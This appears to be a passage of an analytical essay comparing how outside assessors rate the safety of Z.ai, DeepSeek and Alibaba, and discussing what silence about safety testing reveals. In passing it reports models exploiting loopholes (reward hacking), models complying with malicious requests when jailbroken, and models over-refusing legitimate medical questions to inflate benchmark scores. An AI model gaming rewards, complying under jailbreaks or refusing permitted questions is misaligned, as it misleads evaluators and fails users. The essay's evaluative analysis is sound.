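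CAICT later reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times the original rate (a 200% increase) when testers tried to induce it. Because CAICT didn't name the model, a buyer choosing between Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek can't use the result to compare them.

### Safety frameworks and agent benchmarks

SaferAI's framework ratings don't appear to cover any Chinese company, and the three companies here have not published a framework to rate. METR is an American nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how developers manage the risks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, none of them Chinese.

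SaferAI's results and the Index's can differ even in the domain where the Index uses SaferAI's indicators, since the Index's reviewers still gave Alibaba a D- there.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a newer source, covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. Besides Z.ai's poor result on reward hacking, iAfrica reported figures that show how much a company's results depend on the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases, while two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

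### Where the assessments agree on the order

| Assessment | What it measures | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Order of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Company documents and conduct, plus some benchmarks | 0.88 (D-) | 0.47 (F) | 0.87 (D-) | Z.ai and Alibaba about level, DeepSeek third |
| Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Disclosure, out of 100 | No score | 32 | 26 | DeepSeek slightly above Alibaba |
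| CAISI, September 2025 | Capabilities, resistance to attack, political bias | No test | Responded to 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak | No test | None |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Capabilities, resistance to attack, safeguards | Mixed, but better than other Chinese open models | Weaker than Z.ai on most safeguard tests | No test | Z.ai above DeepSeek |
| CAICT, July 2025, via ChinAI | Risk from coding models | Four models, ratings unknown | Two models, ratings unknown | Nine models, at least five medium or high risk | None |
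| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | No framework | No framework | No framework | None |
| Gray Swan, December 2026, via iAfrica | Behaviour of AI agents | Among the worst at reward hacking | No result reported | No result reported | None |

Z.ai's lead over DeepSeek has the best support. The Index bases it mostly on documents and conduct, while CAISI (2026) tested the models directly. CAISI released its assessment on 17 July, about six weeks after the Index's evidence date, so the Index's reviewers can't have relied on it. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, a newer model than those the reviewers graded, so Z.ai's advantage seems to have lasted at least one more release.

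DeepSeek and Alibaba rank in opposite order in the two indexes, but much of the difference comes from timing. DeepSeek was also slightly ahead of Alibaba in the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published the same month as the transparency scores. DeepSeek fell sharply in the next edition, and no newer transparency score is available for comparison.

No assessment in the table except the Index compares Z.ai with Alibaba, and the gap there is too small to rank them.

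Comparing grades domain by domain gives clearer answers than comparing totals. For example, Z.ai received an F in Risk Assessment. When CAISI looked for Z.ai's self-reported results for GLM-5.2, it found none on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. This supports the F, at least as a judgement of what Z.ai discloses, and indicates that the company still hadn't filled this gap by mid-June.

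Z.ai's C- in Current Harms seems less well supported. It is only one step below the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but CAISI found a large gap between GLM-5.2 and American models on sensitive biological questions. The two assessments probably differ because the Index's benchmarks in this domain cover a wide range of everyday harms, including social bias, and a model can do well on them while still answering questions it shouldn't. CAISI's result is more relevant than the C- for readers concerned mainly with biological misuse.

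DeepSeek's D- in the same domain fits the American test results better. Alibaba's C- is the hardest of the three grades to check because the only outside test results are anonymous ones that CAICT produced a year earlier.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Corporate sustainability ratings have a similar problem. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

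The economists divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope account for 38% of it. One agency may rate lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out. Differences in measurement account for 56%. Two agencies may both rate a company's treatment of its workers, but one counts lawsuits and the other staff turnover. Only 6% comes from differences in weights, the importance each agency gives to the subjects it covers.

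Nobody can calculate such percentages for three AI companies and a handful of assessments, many with gaps. Scope probably matters more here than for sustainability ratings, because the six agencies were all trying to rate roughly the same thing, whereas Stanford CRFM's transparency team doesn't claim to measure safety and CAISI doesn't grade how a company is run. For example, DeepSeek could gain several points from Stanford CRFM by publishing a detailed account of its training data, without changing anything that CAISI tests.

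The American and Chinese tests may also score the same behaviour in opposite ways. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China's official idea of AI safety puts political security first. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. If those categories include politics, as they normally would under Chinese content rules, a change that improved the model's results with one government's testers could worsen them with the other's.

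Public and private tests of the same skill can also disagree. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private set that CAISI had built, the gap was wider, with scores of 42% and 61%. Training on the public problems could explain the difference. Similar training on public safety benchmarks would make some of the Index's Current Harms grades too generous.

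The main result seems to depend little on how the Index weights its six domains. DeepSeek's grade is lower than Alibaba's in four of them and both companies have an F in the other two, so ordinary changes to the weights would still leave DeepSeek behind.

Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency that thought well of a company in one category tended to rate it well in others, even where the evidence should have been separate. They call this the rater effect. A reviewer on the Index's panel who was unimpressed by DeepSeek's missing risk assessments might likewise have graded its governance more harshly, which is another possible reason the governance grade fell to an F.

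### Assessments that share evidence

Agreement between two assessments is weaker confirmation if one borrows from the other. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, so if SaferAI missed a document, the Index's grade probably wouldn't reflect it either. For its Current Harms domain, the Index uses HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from the Stanford centre that helped create the Transparency Index. The transparency scores come from separate work, so an error in HELM wouldn't affect them. But HELM's own results can't independently confirm the Current Harms grades, because the Index uses those results in its grading.

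The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index both draw on public documents, and both give credit for a whistleblowing policy, outside tests and published risk thresholds. When DeepSeek publishes none of these, it loses credit in both. The low marks show that DeepSeek discloses little, but they shouldn't be counted as two separate findings that it does little about safety.

Tests on the models themselves are closer to independent evidence, though they can share benchmarks too. Concordia's scores and CAISI's estimates of cyber capability over time both use the hacking puzzles in CyBench. CAISI built its own private benchmarks for safeguards and for resistance to hijacking, so its finding that Z.ai did better than DeepSeek on them doesn't depend on any test the Index used. However, outsiders can't rerun these private benchmarks.

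### What the assessors stand to gain

CAISI has the most obvious national interest. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent department promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which promotes American AI as well as warning about security. The choice of comparisons can help promote American AI without anyone falsifying a result, for instance by testing downloaded Chinese models against American models with all their safeguards in place.

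Still, CAISI describes its set-up in enough detail for readers to spot that difference. It also published findings that don't help the American case, including that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and withstood every public hijacking attack. National interest is a poor explanation for the favourable comparison between Z.ai and DeepSeek, since a government with a reason to criticise Chinese models would gain little by inventing it.

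CAICT, by contrast, has an interest in making Chinese companies look good. It belongs to the ministry responsible for developing China's technology industry, and it works with an industry alliance to bring companies into its tests. Naming the makers of high-risk models could embarrass them and make them less willing to take part. Yet CAICT rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, which is an unfavorable result for Chinese AI. Its interests probably show more in its decision not to name the models than in its ratings.

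The private assessors have interests too. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, so it naturally treats such policies as important. Gray Swan is a business and is releasing 12 safety benchmarks it developed with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An open Nvidia model did worst at resisting hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time, so the partnership doesn't seem to have made Gray Swan lenient toward Nvidia.

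One member of the transparency team, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised every score by then and that he took no further part. The Future of Life Institute's campaigning gives it a reason to mark every company down but no clear reason to favour one country. The reviewers for the July edition criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and the institute stressed that the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe.

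CAICT scheduled another round of tests for June and July 2026. Companies had to register, and CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Each certificate carries a company's name, so this round could allow the comparison that the 2025 results did not. But a company expecting a bad result could choose not to register, so a missing certificate would be as hard to interpret as a missing safety framework.

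## What grades reveal about safety spending that no one discloses

The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Interpreting DeepSeek's F as a sign of low safety effort therefore requires an assumption about how often developers publish their safety work. Figures for the staff, money and computing power devoted to safety would reduce the need for that assumption, but few are available.

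### Staff and money

Z.ai has come closest to giving a figure. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name any teams working mainly on technical safety research, describe each team's work and estimate its full-time technical staff. Z.ai named one team, its Safety Center, and put its size at "10+".

That is a minimum, and the true number could be 11 or 80. The institute asked about research on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous-capability evaluations, and wanted companies to distinguish this from immediate product safety. Z.ai described its team's work as product safety, including preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers to catch harmful content. It may have nobody doing longer-term research, or the people who do it may be on other teams.

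Z.ai still gave a clearer answer than companies with much better grades. OpenAI listed its subteams and their two leaders, Anthropic linked to pages about several of its teams, and Meta named its teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The institute's summary describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one in the Qwen team and one in the security team, but gives no headcount for either.

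Money is even harder to trace. OpenAI's survey answers mention some large sums, but these pay for work outside the company and don't show what OpenAI spends on making its own models safe. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has initially committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research. OpenAI has also budgeted $2 million for grants to outside researchers studying AI and mental health.

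Z.ai and Alibaba are publicly traded, so they publish audited accounts. Accounting standards require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. A safety budget would appear only if a company chose to include it, and Z.ai's breakdown of its September fundraising had no such item. A company that wanted to report one would also have to decide what to count. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is clearly safety work, but training it to follow instructions accurately is harder to classify because it makes the chatbot both safer and easier to sell.

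### How much to conclude from silence

The less often developers publish their test results, the more likely it is that a developer that has published none has still tested. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 developers and half of them test their models for biological risk. If 90% of those that test publish their results, 10 of them stay silent, along with the 100 that don't test. The chance that a silent developer has tested is then 10 in 110, or about 9%. If only 20% of those that test publish, 80 of them stay silent and the chance is 80 in 180, or about 44%.

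More generally, let p be the probability that a developer tests, and q the probability that it publishes its results if it does. The probability that a silent developer has tested is

p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

The table shows the results for three starting estimates.

| Estimate before noticing the silence | If testers publish 90% of the time | If testers publish 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
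| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 76% |

Two reviewers could therefore agree on an F in Risk Assessment, because neither has any results to credit, and still disagree about how likely the company is to run tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argues that this was no reason to skip safety testing. If the only evidence that DeepSeek skipped testing is that it published no results, this argument assumes that DeepSeek would have published results if it had tested.

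SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of Chinese releases had published safety results, which gives a rough idea of how common publishing is. The figure doesn't show how often developers test, because they could have tested many or few of the releases whose results they didn't publish. But because publishing is so rare, it limits how much anyone can learn about a typical release from its lack of published results.

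Suppose the developers tested half of the releases. Since they published results for 3.6% of all releases, they would have published results for about 7% of those they tested. The lack of published results for a release would then lower the probability that it was tested from 50% to about 48%. If they tested only 10% of releases, it would lower the probability from 10% to about 7%. Whatever the true testing rate, the drop is less than four percentage points, because almost every release lacks published results.

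Flagship models may be above the average. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so minor variants pull the average down.

Silence about safety would probably be more informative from a leading American developer than from a Chinese one. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, so a launch without one would be more surprising. SemiAnalysis didn't provide comparable American figures, so we can't say how much more informative it would be.

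### Why a developer might stay silent

Economic theory offers a reason to assume the worst about undisclosed safety spending. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as a sign that it is very bad.

Suppose each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and models are spread evenly along that scale. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing. If nobody published, buyers would assume every model scored 50, the average, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining models would then average 25, so developers above 25 would gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish.

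The argument assumes that publishing is free, that developers can't lie, that buyers care about the score, and that everyone knows the developer has one. AI safety testing meets these conditions poorly. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims, for example, and many customers may care more about a model's price and abilities.

Publishing also has drawbacks. Staff have to write up the results, competitors may learn from them, and details of a biology test could help an attacker. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 20 points on the scale. A developer with a score of 40 would gain nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 20, which is also the average unpublished score if every developer below 40 stays silent. Buyers would still be right to treat an unpublished score as a bad sign, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

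Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the developers have never measured their model's safety. Developers with bad scores can then stay silent and pass as untested. In this example, every tested developer with a score below about 41 would do so. The silent group would average about 41 overall, because it would combine untested models, which average 50, with tested ones, which average about 21.

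A developer that hides a bad score has at least run the test, so anyone judging effort should distinguish it from one that is silent because it never tested. A developer that expects a bad result could skip the test to avoid having one to report. A scorecard would encourage this if it marked a company down more for publishing an alarming result than for publishing nothing.

### What DeepSeek has tested

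DeepSeek's R1 shows that silence can be misleading. The company released the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published its paper on R1 that September. The team added details about the training data and the model's safety in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports testing the model on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in multiple languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding its risk control system raised this to a superior standard. It also admitted that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable.

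If DeepSeek's rating is fair, its test result was mediocre, and anyone who assumed in spring 2025 that it was hiding a terrible one was wrong. DeepSeek published more about the result when a journal's reviewers asked. It may have run the tests before releasing R1, which would show that it checked the model before letting people download it. If it ran them only for the reviewers, that would mainly show that it wanted to get the paper published.

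These tests are the best-documented part of DeepSeek's own safety work, but the results come from the company. *Nature* posted the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) unedited. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks on the released weights, but not the in-house ones. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, whereas real attackers look for new ways in. The American government's jailbreak results for a newer version of R1 are hard to reconcile with a moderate level of safety.

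The paper's safety summary also doesn't mention testing whether R1 could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The summary is good evidence that DeepSeek tests for harmful answers, but it gives little evidence about whether the company tests for frontier risks.

In a public document about its models and training, DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and develops internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab 48. The statement doesn't give results for any particular model, so outsiders have little to check.

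The evidence for private tests of frontier risks is weaker still. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said DeepSeek had evaluated its models for such risks. A reader who finds this credible might start from 80% in the table above instead of 50%. If developers rarely publish such tests, DeepSeek's silence would lower that estimate only to 76%. But even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that DeepSeek tested later models such as V4, or that it would have delayed a release over a bad result. The assessment it commissioned from Concordia is stronger evidence of effort, though not of testing before release.

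### Indirect signs of effort

Graders can't see safety budgets, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as staff numbers, research papers, published tests and model behavior.

Staff numbers show whether a company has assigned anyone to safety, but they are a poor guide to spending. If Z.ai had ten safety engineers at $200,000 each a year (an invented figure), they would cost $2 million, or 0.04% of the $5 billion it raised in September. Computing power could cost far more. OpenAI told the institute that a frontier-class reasoning model, set to maximum reasoning effort, reviews the full conversation history of its standard internal coding agents. A few people could run such a system, so staff numbers might not reflect its computing bill. A company could also raise its safety headcount by moving content moderators into the safety team, without becoming any safer.

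Safety papers show that a company employs people who can do the research and allows them to publish it. For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute starts with AI Lab Watch, a tracker last updated in September 2025, then adds newer papers and companies that the tracker doesn't cover. Counting papers favours companies that publish small pieces of work, such as OpenAI, which has a blog for alignment research in progress. The institute credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research built into its products, but that research may never become a paper. A company could also increase its count by presenting ordinary reliability work as safety research, or by publishing methods that it never uses in its own models.

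Published tests are better evidence because outsiders can try to reproduce a result for a named model. But some tests take very little effort. SemiAnalysis counted any specific result on subjects such as toxicity, privacy or refusals, so a developer could meet its standard by automatically running one toxicity benchmark for every release.

More demanding tests are better evidence of effort. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to perform well on biological and cyber tasks, to estimate how dangerous other people could make it, and published its findings. Such a test requires specialist data, staff and computing time. It is particularly relevant to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, because anyone who downloads one of their open models can retrain it in the same way. OpenAI didn't run this test on GPT-5.5, on the grounds that it doesn't release that model's weights.

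Model behaviour is the only one of these signs that outsiders can measure without relying on what the developer publishes. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit Z.ai's description of its safety team quite well. The team works on preventing jailbreaks, and the model did better against jailbreaks in CAISI's tests than on cyber exploits and biology. A team focused on product safety might produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

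Results can also vary widely within one company. One Google model did very badly on one of Gray Swan's tests while another did very well on a different test, so a single result is a poor measure of Google's safety effort.

Some of a model's good behaviour may even come from another company's work. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says it didn't deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of the base model's training. If knowledge can spread this way, the tendency to refuse certain requests might too, and DeepSeek's benchmark scores would then partly reflect safety training that OpenAI had paid for.

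A developer can also improve its benchmark scores by training on similar questions, or by making the model refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including legitimate questions from doctors.

A company has more control over what it publishes than over what outsiders find in private tests. So if Z.ai published more safety research and its next model also did better on CAISI's private benchmarks, that would be much better evidence of greater effort than either improvement alone.

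### Money, chips, staff or will

A developer that hasn't tested its model for biological risk would get the same grade whatever the reason. It may have lacked the money for specialists, needed all its chips for training, or been unable to find qualified staff. Or its managers may not have thought the test worthwhile. These problems have different remedies. A grant or free computing time would help a company that wanted to test but lacked the resources, though it would do little if the company had the resources and didn't care.

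The cost of the missing work gives some indication of why a company hasn't done it. A human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, requires participants, expert supervision and time, so a small company may have good reasons for not running one. Publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering the institute's survey costs very little and requires no chips. Z.ai answered the survey but Alibaba, which has far more resources, didn't, and lack of money can't plausibly explain that.

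Alibaba's decision not to answer doesn't show that it is indifferent to safety. Its lawyers may have advised against answering, or its managers may have seen little benefit in helping an American campaign group grade them. A company could withhold information for either reason while spending heavily on safety.

Changes over time can also help rule out explanations. DeepSeek's latest funding round came after the evidence date for the July grades. If it still publishes no dangerous-capability evaluations of its own in 2027, lack of money will be a much less convincing explanation. A chip shortage could still be a factor, because export controls limit what DeepSeek can buy. But many safety tests need only a tiny fraction of the computing power required to train a frontier model, so a shortage would better explain the lack of an ambitious research programme than the lack of basic tests.

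### How outsiders could see more

The most direct solution would be for companies to publish audited figures for safety staff and computing power. Auditors could check the staff figures against payroll records and the computing figures against usage logs. To make the figures comparable, companies would need a shared definition of safety work that separated dangerous-capability evaluations, safeguards and longer-term research from ordinary product work. Even then, the figures would show how much a company had put into safety but not how well it had used those resources.

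The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a different kind of audit. According to Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, larger developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The audit could show whether a developer had run the tests it promised, but not necessarily what those tests cost. A company with an undemanding framework could also pass easily.

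Outside testers could provide more direct evidence if they had access before a model's release. The institute's survey lists five levels of technical access, from the ordinary customer interface to the model's internal workings. OpenAI said it had given testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind had provided a version with safety filters switched off. The public may still not learn the results. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release findings, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards.

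Anyone can already test the open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba after release, but outsiders can't see what the companies did beforehand. A trusted tester could examine a company's dated test records and publicly confirm that it had tested for biological risk before release, without revealing the details. This would address the problem Dye identified, because outsiders would at least know whether there were results to disclose.

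Laws could require companies to provide some of this evidence, and some existing laws can apply to Chinese developers. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and report serious incidents, although much of this information goes to regulators rather than the public.

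California's SB 53 covers developers according to how much computing power they use for training, and its fuller duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither criterion depends on nationality. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but DeepSeek and Z.ai may not, and outsiders may not know how much computing power any of the three used for a given model. California could also struggle to enforce the law against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. China's binding rules still don't require tests for frontier risks.

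None of these laws requires a company to disclose its safety budget. Stock market rules might be a quicker way to get this disclosed. Hong Kong's exchange already requires listed companies to report each year on environmental, social and governance matters, so Z.ai and Alibaba could include the staff and computing power they devote to safety. If DeepSeek goes ahead with a listing, investors could ask it to state in its prospectus how many people tested its latest model, how much computing time they used, and whether they finished before the release.
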